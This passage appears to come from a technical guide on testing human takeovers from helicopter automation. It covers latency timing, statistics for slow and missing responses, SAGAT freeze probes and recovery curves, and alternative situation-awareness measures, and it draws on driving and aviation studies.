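- the delay before the pilot starts to carry out the instruction
- the delay before the aircraft reacts to the pilot's command
- the delay before the change shows on the controller's screen

Both pilot delays start when the controller stops speaking, so they overlap, and adding up all four parts would count some seconds twice.

In one experiment, a stand-in pilot waited an extra 1.5 or 5 seconds before replying and again before acting. Even with both delays at 1.5 seconds, the pilot began to carry out instructions an average of 6.3 seconds after the controller finished giving them. Controllers found the wait for a reply acceptable 92% of the time with the short delay and 64% with the long one. The simulated aircraft reacted instantly, so the experiment did not measure how long a real aircraft takes to respond.

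A takeover trial can use the same breakdown, except that if the takeover request is spoken, the clock should start at its first word, because the aircraft keeps getting closer to the ground while the message plays.

Suppose the pilot in the invented log sits on the ground and the data link adds 0.7 seconds each way. The request reaches her at 0.9 seconds. She responds exactly as before, so her first purposeful input leaves the ground station at 7.5 seconds and reaches the helicopter at 8.2. The ground station's log, which starts when the tone sounds, shows a latency of 6.6 seconds, while the helicopter's log shows 8.2. At 100 knots, the helicopter flies about 80 metres in the extra 1.6 seconds. Testers need the 6.6-second figure to compare pilots or displays, and the 8.2-second figure to compare with the 20 seconds available. They should time-stamp every message at both ends, since link delays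 vary and subtracting an average would leave errors in individual takeovers.

A recent experiment with an uncrewed ground vehicle shows how easily the starting point for timing a response can shift. For *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos from a supply vehicle and from a drone flying about 10 seconds ahead of it. The vehicle stopped at a possible obstacle and asked for help, and the participant pressed a key either to take over or to let it continue. In some videos, the drone's camera showed a blocked road where the vehicle's camera showed a clear one. Participants took over in 31.8% of these cases, compared with 7.6% when the two views agreed. The average decision took 3.57 seconds, and conflicting views did not make it significantly longer.

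That last result is doubtful. By mistake, three of the four kinds of video showed a still picture from the drone 4 to 7 seconds before the request, which gave participants a head start that the measured times don't include. Both kinds with conflicting views had the early picture, but only one of the two with matching views did, so the mistake could have hidden a real slowdown, as Andersson and Othman also suspect. The 3.57 seconds also covers only the time to make a decision, because the vehicle was standing still and nobody drove it after pressing the key. A real takeover would have taken longer.

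### Why people with more time take longer

Soares and colleagues drew on an earlier meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which measured what speeds takeovers up and slows them down. It combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The most reliable evidence comes from studies that changed one condition and kept the rest the same.

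| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |

Each figure comes from between 4 and 17 studies. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and their endpoints varied and included steering, braking and pressing a button. The figures therefore indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in a helicopter. The practice effect also affects the overall mean, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions.

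Average response times and their spreads rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. One likely reason is that conditions lengthen response times by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, holding a device makes the average takeover about 26% longer. If the same percentage applied to individuals, a driver who normally takes 2 seconds would take about half a second longer, and one who normally takes 8 seconds would take about 2 seconds longer. A condition that slows the average pilot slightly may therefore add much more time to the slowest pilots' responses.

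Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of available time by distinguishing, as earlier research on braking did, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. The results on age also hint that takeover times partly reflect choice. Reactions generally slow with age, yet Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time in their meta-analysis, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

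Liang and colleagues list experiments that varied the time available. One, by Wu and colleagues (2024), covered a wide range.

| Time available | Mean takeover time | Share of the time used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 69% |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 43% |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 32% |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 21% |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over took longer to respond than drivers given 3, but still had more time left over. The increase stopped at around 11 seconds, presumably because drivers had seen what they needed to see. But in Clark and Feng's experiment, drivers responded slightly faster with 7.5 seconds than with 4.5.

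Fast takeovers can be a bad sign. Sekadakis and Yannis's 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. The quick takeovers may not have caused the crashes, since an emergency makes people respond quickly and also makes a crash more likely. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the time available grows past what the driver needs and then get worse, partly because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They describe this pattern only in outline and do not say how much time gives the best results.

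Testers can find out whether a slow pilot could have been faster. The eye tracker shows whether Pilot B, who took 9 seconds, spent them studying the terrain or looking for the right display. A more direct test is to give the same pilots a few takeovers with only 8 seconds available. If Pilot B then responds in 4 seconds, he chose to take longer when he had 20. If he still needs 9, he is too slow for the shorter takeovers, which testers couldn't see when he had 20 seconds.

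### Slow responses and missing ones

Response times have a long tail on the slow side, since nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take very long. A mean describes such data poorly. Suppose pilots average 5.7 seconds with each of two alarms, and their response times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. With the first alarm, the median is 5 seconds, but 5% of pilots take longer than 11.4. With the second, the median is 5.5 seconds, and only 5% take longer than 8.3. If the aircraft were 10 seconds from a ridge, the second alarm would be much safer, even though the means are the same.

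A trial report should therefore give the median and a high percentile, such as the 90th, along with the mean. Estimating high percentiles takes a lot of data. Only about 7 of the example trial's 144 takeovers lie above the 95th percentile, and only 1 or 2 of the 24 first takeovers do.

Some operators never respond. In a study of crewed aircraft cited by Vu and colleagues, controllers had to repeat 12% of their messages, sometimes because the pilot had not answered. A pilot who has not responded within 20 seconds has no latency to record, so analysts may leave that trial out. Zhang and colleagues point out that the takeover studies left such people out of their averages, which makes the published times too short.

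Statisticians call such an observation censored. The exact latency is unknown, but an analysis can still use the fact that it is longer than 20 seconds. In a hypothetical comparison, 12 pilots make their first takeover with interface X and 12 others with interface Y.

- **Interface X:** 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 seconds, and three pilots who never respond
- **Interface Y:** 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12 seconds

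If the testers drop the three non-responders, X averages 4.4 seconds and Y averages 7.0, so X looks much better. If they instead count the time each pilot left the helicopter without an input, up to the 20-second limit, X averages 8.3 seconds and Y still averages 7.0, so Y looks better. Statisticians call this second kind of average the restricted mean.

A survival curve shows more than either average. It plots the share of pilots who have not yet responded at each moment. (The name comes from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive.)

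| Time since request | No input yet, interface X | No input yet, interface Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 58% | 92% |
| 6 s | 25% | 50% |
| 8 s | 25% | 17% |
| 12 s | 25% | 0% |
| 20 s | 25% | 0% |

The curves cross between 6 and 8 seconds. Most pilots respond sooner with X, and its median is still shorter, at 5 seconds against 6.5, but a quarter of its pilots hit the hillside. X would be the better choice with a ridge 6 seconds away, and Y would be better with 20 seconds available. The sample is too small to settle this, though. If the interfaces were equally good and three of the 24 pilots were going to miss the alarm with either one, all three would be in the same group about 22% of the time.

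Sometimes observation of a pilot ends early, for example because the recording fails. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to draw a survival curve, counts that pilot until observation ends. Suppose the recording of one of Y's slower pilots stops at 5.5 seconds. By then 3 of the 12 pilots have responded, so 9/12 have not. Eight pilots remain under observation, and 3 of them respond at 6 seconds, so 5/8 of them have not responded. The estimated share of all pilots who have not responded by 6 seconds is therefore 9/12 × 5/8, or 47%.

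This works only if the reason for stopping has nothing to do with how the pilot was doing. That is usually true of a recording fault, or of a safety pilot who always steps in at second 15. If the safety pilot steps in early whenever someone looks lost, the condition fails, because the testers would be treating the lost pilots as if they were about to respond as quickly as everyone else. The testers can then recalculate the curve as if those pilots had never responded, and report both versions.

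### Differences between pilots

A habitually slow pilot in the example trial is likely to be slow in all six takeovers. An analysis that treats the 144 latencies as coming from 144 people will be too confident. A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each pilot a personal adjustment:

ln(latency) = typical value + effect of the interface + effect of a first takeover + pilot's adjustment + remaining variation

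The logarithm, ln, turns percentage changes into additions, so an interface effect of 0.2 means latencies about 22% longer (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22). Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of model but adjusted for each study instead of each pilot. Versions built for survival data, called accelerated failure time models, also accept censored observations, so a pilot who never responds is counted as "more than 20 seconds".

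Suppose the typical latency is 5 seconds and, on the natural-log scale, the standard deviation is 0.3 for the pilots' adjustments and 0.4 for the remaining variation. About one pilot in six would then have a personal median latency above 6.7 seconds. An army could use that figure to decide whether to train its slower pilots or issue the request earlier for everyone.

The model also offers a check on the non-responders. With these numbers, a latency above 20 seconds should occur in about 0.3% of takeovers, or less than once in 144. If five takeovers pass without a response, those pilots were probably not just the slow end of the same distribution. They may not have heard the tone, or may have thought that the automation still had control, and the testers should report them separately and look for the cause. (Estimating the risk of a missed deadline from the slow end of the latencies takes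 further assumptions.)

Results from such models can depend on how the analyst sets them up. Andersson and Othman fitted a mixed-effects model to their decision times and found that people who drove often took 2.05 seconds longer than people who rarely drove (p = 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). When they compared the frequent drivers with the average of all participants, the difference was not significant. They also tested gaming experience and sense of direction, and testing more traits makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. The plan for a handoff trial should therefore fix the model, the endpoint and the comparisons along with the thresholds.

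## Using freeze probes to time the recovery of situation awareness

Pilot A moved the stick 2 seconds after the takeover request, but 10 seconds later he still had not noticed the ridge. A timing log would not show that he had missed it. Testers have to ask a pilot questions to find out what he knows at a given moment, but a pilot at 200 feet cannot answer them and fly properly at the same time. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) therefore stops the simulation while the pilot answers.

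Unlike most research on takeovers, SAGAT comes from military flying. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, introduced it in a 1987 report for the aircraft manufacturer Northrop, and its early users worked mostly with fighter simulators.

### The procedure

Endsley gives detailed instructions in her chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). A tester who follows them goes through these steps:

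1. Derive the questions from the operator's goals. Testers interview experienced pilots and break each goal, such as clearing the next ridge, into decisions and the information each decision needs. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, call this goal-directed task analysis and warn that it takes a lot of time.
2. Cover perception, comprehension and projection. In an experiment that Green and colleagues describe, an operator monitoring a fully automated system understood the situation less well than with partial automation or none. Questions about heights and headings alone could miss such a loss.
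3. Decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. Endsley's example is a groundspeed within 10 miles an hour of the true one.
4. Let the pilots practise. Three to five freezes are usually enough for them to get used to the questions.
5. Freeze the simulation without warning and blank every display. As a rule of thumb, Endsley allows no freeze in the first three to five minutes of a run and no two freezes within a minute of each other. Crew members may not talk, and all of them answer at the same time.
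6. Ask a random selection from the full list, including questions that seem unimportant at that moment. If testers asked only about urgent matters, the questions would tell the pilot what was urgent. Pilots who are unsure should guess.
7. Restart after a fixed time, such as two minutes, even if the pilot has not finished.
8. Compare the answers with what the simulator logged at the moment of the freeze. An unanswered question counts as wrong. Where the computer holds no true value, as with some questions about meaning, an experienced observer who has all the information supplies the answer.

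### Six questions for the example trial

The full list in the example trial has 30 questions, ten for each level of awareness. Each freeze draws two from each level, and one draw might look like this.

| Level | Question | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is your height above the ground? | Within 30 feet of the logged value |
| Perception | Which way is the helicopter banked, and how steeply? | Right direction, within 5 degrees |
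| Comprehension | What made the last turn necessary? | The ridge |
| Comprehension | Which slope is closest to your present flight path? | The slope that the terrain data show |
| Projection | If you levelled out now and held this height, would you clear the ground for the next 15 seconds? | The result when the simulator runs forward from the freeze |
| Projection | Which way must you turn next, and how soon? | Right direction, within 5 seconds |

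All six questions make sense to a pilot who has flown by hand throughout, which is necessary because the manual runs supply the standard for recovery. "Why did the automation ask you to take over?" is a useful question, but pilots in a manual run cannot answer it, so testers should score it separately.

The choice of questions strongly affects the score. Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023), in *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, asked 78 people to rate how important various facts are for a safe takeover, and then froze a driving simulator during takeovers by 32 drivers. In a roadworks scenario, drivers answered 71% of the most important questions correctly and 14% of the least important ones. A tester could therefore raise or lower the total by changing the mix of questions. This is one reason to compare pilots' scores during recovery with scores on the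 same questions in manual flight, rather than with a fixed pass mark.

### From single freezes to a recovery curve

A freeze shows what the pilot knows at one moment. To find out how long awareness takes to recover, testers need freezes at several points after the takeover.

Each takeover can supply only one point on the recovery curve, because freezing it at 3 seconds would affect the pilot's answers at a second freeze at 6 seconds. During the first pause, she would have two minutes to think about where she was, and the questions would tell her what to look for when the displays came back.

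Each pilot in the example trial therefore flies five extra takeovers, one for each delay, in an order that varies from pilot to pilot. Each delay starts when the automation disengages. To count from the takeover request instead, testers would add the time the pilot took to disengage the automation, which was 4.1 seconds in the earlier log. Each pilot also answers six questions when a manual run is frozen. The testers spread these manual freezes over the same parts of the valley as the takeover freezes, because some places are harder to keep track of.

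The average score in the manual runs is 0.82, meaning that pilots answer 82% of the questions correctly. After a takeover, the invented scores are:

| Delay after takeover | Average score | Shortfall from manual flight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 6 s | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 s | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 15 s | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 25 s | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Suppose the plan defines recovery as a score within 0.05 of manual flight, which is 0.77 or better. The pilots are just short of that at 15 seconds and past it at 25. If the score rises in a straight line between those two points, it gains 0.04 in 10 seconds, so the missing 0.01 takes 2.5 seconds:

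15 + 10 × (0.77 − 0.76) / (0.80 − 0.76) = 17.5 seconds

The recovery time depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the same scores give a recovery time of 13.2 seconds, and with 0.03 they give 22.5 seconds. The curve is nearly flat by then, so a small change in the margin changes the recovery time a lot. Testers should choose the margin before the trial and publish the whole curve.

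Guessing also distorts the scale. If blind guesses would earn a score of 0.25, a score of 0.35 at 3 seconds means that pilots knew only about 13% of the answers, since (0.35 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.13. By the same formula, pilots in manual flight knew 76%.

### How much the 17.5 seconds can bear

With 24 pilots and six questions, each point on the curve is based on 144 answers. At 15 seconds, the pilots answered about 109 correctly. Two more correct answers at that point would have put the recovery time just under 15 seconds. If they had given five fewer correct answers at 25 seconds, the curve would never have reached the threshold.

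To calculate the uncertainty, testers can subtract each pilot's score in the manual run from the same pilot's score at a given delay, which gives 24 differences per delay. If all the answers were independent, the differences at 10 seconds would have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Suppose the actual standard deviation is 0.27 at every delay, because some pilots catch up faster than others. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.27/√24, or 0.055. With 24 pilots, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.07 standard errors, or 0.114, either side of the average.

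| Delay | Shortfall from manual flight | 95% interval | Recovered to within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.58 | No |
| 6 s | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.43 | No |
| 10 s | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.28 | No |
| 15 s | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Unclear |
| 25 s | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 | Unclear |

At 10 seconds the whole interval lies above 0.05, so the pilots had not recovered. At 15 and 25 seconds the interval includes both recovery and a shortfall of more than 0.10. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that recovery took longer than 10 seconds, but it sets no upper limit. Even the 10-second finding is fragile, because with a standard deviation of 0.30 the interval at 10 seconds would start at 0.04, and the testers could not rule out recovery by then.

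Showing that pilots have recovered is much harder than showing that they have not. The trial would need about 310 pilots for the interval around a shortfall of 0.02 to stay below 0.05. Asking more questions at each freeze would help somewhat but would make the pauses longer.

There are even fewer data for each individual question. Endsley suggests, from experience, collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for each design under test. In the example trial, 144 answers spread over 30 questions come to about five each, so the testers can say how much pilots knew overall after 10 seconds, but not whether they knew about the ridge. They also cannot give a recovery time for any one pilot, because with six questions, a single answer changes a pilot's score by 0.17, more than three times the margin.

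Some trials give no score for the recovery curve. A pilot who does not respond never takes over, so the delay has no starting point, and one who hits the hillside after 12 seconds cannot be questioned at 15. If testers leave these cases out, the later points on the curve will describe only the pilots who coped, so they should report the missing freezes beside each score.

### Experiments on awareness and elapsed time

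The closest thing to a published recovery curve comes from a laboratory study of driving. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people each watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on an overhead view and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own.

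People needed different amounts of time for different facts. They got no better at counting the cars after about 7 seconds, or at placing them after about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip. That order makes sense because a viewer has to find a car before she can watch how it moves. Researchers who ask only where things are would therefore measure a shorter recovery time than if they also asked where things are going.

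The experiment separated the effect of viewing time from the effect of where the clip ended. Two groups saw the same traffic up to the same final moment, but one group's clip started earlier. Participants who saw the longer clip judged speed better in 23 of the 24 situations. A helicopter trial could use the same method by freezing the simulation near the same ridge for every pilot and varying when the takeover request comes.

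But nobody in the study took over anything. The participants watched attentively from the first frame, knew what the task would be, and had no tablet or radio to put aside. Lu and colleagues say their times may be too short for this reason. The study also had no group that had been driving all along, so the results show when people stopped improving, which may not be when they knew as much as a driver in control.

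*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, by Samuel and colleagues (2016), compares simulator drivers who drove throughout with drivers who got control back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a place where a hazard might appear. Before the transfer, the second group spent more than a minute on a task inside the car, with instructions not to look at the road. The researchers tracked the drivers' eyes to see whether they anticipated the hazard. A glance at the right place suggests that a driver expects something there, though it is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct answer. Those who had driven throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to match those who had driven throughout. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put the usual finding for visually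 distracted drivers at about 7 seconds.

A third study used SAGAT questions and found longer times. In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness* (Tan and Zhang, 2021), 30 people played a game on their phones while a video showed an automated car approaching a motorway exit. A takeover request came between 6 and 60 seconds before the exit. When they felt ready, they pressed a key that froze the video, then answered 12 questions about their own car and two others. These are the percentages of correct answers at four of the twelve lead times.

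| Time from request to exit | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 47.5 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| 16 s | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| 30 s | 80.8 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 75.0 |
| 60 s | 80.0 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 67.3 |

Tan and Zhang conclude that the benefit of more time levels off at 16 to 30 seconds, and they recommend making the request 16 to 60 seconds ahead. The upper end of that range depends on a statistical adjustment. People given 60 seconds answered 67.3% of the questions correctly, slightly less than the 68.7% for people given 14 seconds. But the model ranks 60 seconds clearly higher because it adjusts for how far the car still was from the exit when people pressed the key. In effect, it estimates what people with a long warning would have known if they had waited until they were closer. Designers interested in how aware drivers were at the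 time should look at the unadjusted scores.

The peak at 16 seconds is also somewhat doubtful. Each lead time seems to have had its own stretch of road, so the 16-second exit may just have been an easy one. The analysis also left out 35 runs in which people missed the exit, and those people were probably among the least aware.

The study is still useful to a helicopter tester because it also found that awareness was lower in each person's first two runs than in later ones. The example trial has to put its frozen takeovers after the six scored ones so that the first scored takeover is still a surprise. Its recovery curve therefore describes pilots who have already practised, and a crew facing its first real fault would probably take longer to recover awareness.

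All three experiments concern driving, and each measured something slightly different, so 7, 8 and 16 seconds are not estimates of the same quantity. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) asked Army helicopter pilots SAGAT questions in a study comparing voluntary and forced handoffs. A motorway driver mostly has to find a few cars on a flat road, while a pilot in a valley also has to work out height, terrain and the reason for a turn. This gives some reason to expect that pilots take longer to recover, but only a trial with pilots can show how much longer.

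### Does the freeze disturb the flying?

*Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues of 17 techniques for possible use in military command systems, reports the common criticism that freezes intrude on the task. A pilot may fly differently when expecting an interruption, and may have lost track of the task after one.

Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who averaged 2,803 flying hours. They flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, she told them there would be no freeze. In another third, they expected a possible freeze that never came, and in the rest, the simulation stopped once for two minutes. The number of enemy aircraft they shot down was almost identical in all three conditions (p = 0.86). The pilots were shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that did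 not come, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.22).

This is good evidence against a large effect. It is weaker evidence against a small one, which would be harder to detect with only six pilots and an analysis that did not separate differences in their skill from other chance variation. Kills and losses are also coarse measures, since a pilot could fly poorly for ten seconds after a freeze and still win the fight.

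Endsley had likewise found earlier, in one experiment in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, that up to three freezes in a 15-minute run did no visible harm. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) reviewed 243 studies and concluded that SAGAT neither intrudes on performance nor relies too much on memory. She invented the technique, so a reader might want someone else to repeat the review, but the number of studies makes it hard to dismiss.

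Most of this objection does not apply to a recovery curve anyway. The score comes from the moment of the freeze, so nothing the pilot does after the restart can affect it. Expecting to be stopped could affect the score, but the fighter pilots said it made no difference to them.

### Does it test memory instead of awareness?

Once the displays go blank, the pilot has to answer from memory. She may have known her height at the moment of the freeze and forgotten it by the sixth question. Or she may never have memorised it, because she could always read it from an instrument. In both cases, she would get the SAGAT question wrong.

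Endsley found no sign of forgetting in freezes of up to five or six minutes. Lu and colleagues cite a driving study by Gugerty in which people forgot where some cars were while they were still reporting the positions of others. Both results may be right, because fighter pilots can relate what they saw of a battle to years of training, but drivers have little to help them remember the position of one ordinary car among six.

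Testers can check for forgetting in their own data. If the six questions come in random order, scores should be about the same for the first question asked and the last. A steady decline would suggest that the pilots are forgetting, and the testers could then ask fewer questions. Comparing the scores with those from manual runs also helps, because pilots forget in manual runs too. The comparison does not help if people forget a newly formed picture of the situation faster than one they have held for ten minutes.

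### Do the questions tell pilots what to watch?

A pilot who has been asked which slope was closest is likely to look at the slopes after her next takeover, so the test itself raises her score. Endsley's defence against this is a long list of questions. If they cover everything a pilot would normally attend to, she can prepare only by paying attention to all of it. Endsley adds that testers with a special interest, such as terrain, should still ask about other things each time, because an apparent gain in one area may only reflect attention taken from another.

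The defence weakens with each freeze. If the list has 30 questions and six are asked at each freeze, a pilot who goes through five frozen takeovers and one frozen manual run will have seen about 22 of them, not counting any she saw in practice. A longer list would slow this down, but each question would get fewer answers. Collier and Follesø, who adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, used a list of 105 questions and asked 12 at a time.

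Timing is the more serious problem for a recovery curve. Endsley advises against linking freezes to particular events, because participants in earlier studies worked out the link and prepared. But a recovery curve needs freezes a few seconds after a takeover. If every takeover in the second half of the trial led to a freeze, the pilots would soon expect questions after each alarm, and might scan the displays for answers instead of flying.

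The testers can hide the link between takeovers and freezes by adding takeovers with no freeze, and freezes at random moments in ordinary automated and manual flight. These extra runs take simulator time and add no data directly to the curve. Because the order of the delays varies, the testers can also compare each pilot's first frozen takeover with her last. If scores rise over the session regardless of the delay, the pilots are learning the test, and the first freezes deserve more weight.

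### Why frozen takeovers cannot also score the flying

Using the same takeovers to measure awareness and control-input quality would save a lot of time. Schwindt and colleagues tried this with drivers who read on a phone or tablet for about ten minutes, received a takeover request, and answered 21 questions during a freeze just before the automation switched off. The simulation then restarted, and the researchers scored how the drivers steered and braked. Total awareness scores did not correlate with any measure of the takeover, whether or not the researchers gave more weight to the important questions.

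With 32 drivers, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest one. Schwindt and colleagues suggest that the scenarios may have been too easy. Another possible reason is that the freeze lasted up to six minutes, which gave even drivers with a poor understanding of the situation plenty of time to think about the road ahead, with 21 questions as hints. The researchers relied on Endsley's finding that such pauses do no harm, but that finding was based on the results of whole air battles, not on the first few seconds of steering after a restart.

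The difficulty is worse for a helicopter. A freeze at 3 seconds interrupts the takeover before most pilots have done anything worth scoring. After the restart, the pilot has to readjust to the stick in the middle of a turn, having had two extra minutes to think. Her inputs might be better or worse than in a real takeover, and the testers could not tell which. Endsley herself suggests, as a precaution, leaving half the runs without freezes when testers also want to measure performance.

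The example trial goes further, taking latency, control inputs and errors only from the six uninterrupted takeovers and awareness only from the five frozen ones. The testers therefore cannot tell how much a pilot knew during a takeover she flew badly. They can only test whether pilots who score well on awareness in the frozen takeovers also tend to fly well in the uninterrupted ones, and with 24 pilots they will detect only a strong correlation.

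## Measuring awareness when the trial cannot be paused or the measures disagree

Testers can't pause a real helicopter at 200 feet to question the pilot, so in a live trial they need other ways to find out what she knows. In *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), Moens, Lydon and colleagues combined 14 earlier reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. They sorted the tools into four groups: questions with checkable answers, self-ratings, observer ratings, and physiological measures such as eye tracking. Most of the tools had little supporting evidence. SAGAT had the most, and they recommend using it wherever stopping the task is safe.

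A live trial can still include some freezes. Green and colleagues suggest adding short "excursions" to operational tests, in which some participants spend less than a day on a simpler simulated mission with pauses for questions. Pilots in the example trial could fly the uninterrupted takeovers in a real aircraft and the frozen ones in a simulator. But awareness may return faster or slower in a real valley than in a simulated one, and finding out requires a measure that works in flight.

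### Asking questions in flight

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays on. A signal alerts the pilot to a waiting question, she accepts it when she has time, and the testers time her correct answers. A pilot who knows which slope is closest should answer at once. One who knows only where to look needs a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search. SPAM therefore gives some credit for knowing where to look, but SAGAT does not.

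Letting the pilot choose when to answer can hide her confusion during a takeover. Suppose a question arrives 3 seconds after the automation disengages. A pilot who understands the situation accepts it at 5 seconds. A confused pilot concentrates on the turn and accepts it at 18 seconds, after she has caught up. Both then answer in 2 seconds, so SPAM gives them the same score. Testers can also record how long each pilot waited before accepting, but a long wait may only mean that she was busy.

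Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies also compared SPAM with SAGAT on sensitivity, the share of studies in which a technique detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had expected. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other real-time probes, which are questions asked during the task. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well. SPAM avoids stopping the task but seems to disturb it more than SAGAT does. It interfered with the task in 40% of the studies that checked (6 out of 15, according to Moens and colleagues), while none of 11 studies found that SAGAT did so.

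Those figures probably overstate the gap in sensitivity. The 94% comes from 64 studies that followed the SAGAT procedure properly, and across all 152 studies the figure was 85.5%. The calculation also assumes that the expected differences were real. If a new display did not change awareness, a technique that correctly found no difference would count as insensitive.

Testers can make real-time questions part of the mission by having someone play a controller who asks over the radio which side of the ridge the helicopter will pass. The pilot then can't choose when to answer, at least if she treats the call as urgent. The call may still distract her at the worst moment, or remind her about the ridge. Takeovers with such calls should be left out of the scores for control inputs, for the same reason as frozen ones.

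Crews also make reports without being prompted. Green and colleagues propose scoring the information that commanders routinely require from soldiers, such as the position and type of a target. Testers would compare the reports with what was there and record how many items the crew reported, how many were right and how long the reports took. A standing order to report obstacles after every takeover would produce such data in a live helicopter trial. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the method. Also, a crew that reports an obstacle late may have seen it early but been too busy to speak.

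### Ratings by pilots and observers

Self-ratings are cheap and do not interrupt anything. The best known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which pilots usually fill in after a flight. They rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had to give (the supply), and how well they understood the situation. The usual total is:

understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a pilot rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 5, for a total of 4. On an easier route, she rates demand at 3 and leaves the other ratings the same. Her total rises to 7, although she understood no more. Critics have long argued that SART largely measures workload, and this example shows how that can happen.

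Self-ratings also depend on pilots knowing what they missed. Pilot A, who climbed over a ridge without noticing it, might well rate his understanding highly, especially since the helicopter came through safely. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people answered factual questions about their situation and said how confident they were in each answer. Their SART scores rose with their confidence but fell as their answers became more accurate.

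Confidence is still worth measuring alongside accuracy. A pilot who wrongly believes that the valley bends left will probably look again if unsure, but has no reason to check if certain. Testers could ask for a confidence rating with each SAGAT answer and report the share of answers that were both wrong and confident.

Observer ratings replace the pilot's opinion with an expert's. The Situation Awareness Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (SABARS), for example, was originally designed to rate infantry platoon leaders in urban operations. Green and colleagues cite some evidence that its scores agree with answers to factual questions and predict performance, but one of the supporting studies had only 14 participants. Testers who want a version for helicopter pilots would have to develop and check it themselves.

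An observer sees only behaviour, so someone in the next seat could have thought Pilot B was lost when he sat still for 9 seconds to study the terrain, and Pilot A's instant climb might have looked like mastery. Fowlkes and colleagues reduced this guesswork in a study of US helicopter crews by specifying in advance what a crew should do at each scripted event, so that expert observers only had to mark whether it happened. For the left turn in the example trial, the list of expected actions might include telling the crew which way the helicopter will turn and looking towards the ridge before changing the bank.

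### Eye tracking and planted changes

An eye tracker records continuously, so it can show what a pilot looked at in each second after a takeover, but not whether she understood what she saw. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed studies that compared such recordings with direct measures of awareness. Of the ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation between at least one eye measure and the scores, which is weak support for inferring awareness from eye measures.

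Gaze is easier to interpret when testers ask the pilot to look at something. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested this with five military helicopter pilots directing up to seven drones from a simulated cockpit. A message named a drone, and the researchers timed how long the pilot's eyes took to move from the message to that drone on the map. Pilots who knew where the drone was looked almost straight at it, while those who had mixed up two drones often looked first at the wrong one, which tended to be one they had used recently.

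The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues conclude that awareness declined once pilots had more than two drones, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the times with two and four drones were close. The pilots started with one drone and gained the others gradually, so practice may have hidden some of the decline. For a handoff trial, the wrong first glances may be more useful than the times, because they show what a pilot mistakenly believed.

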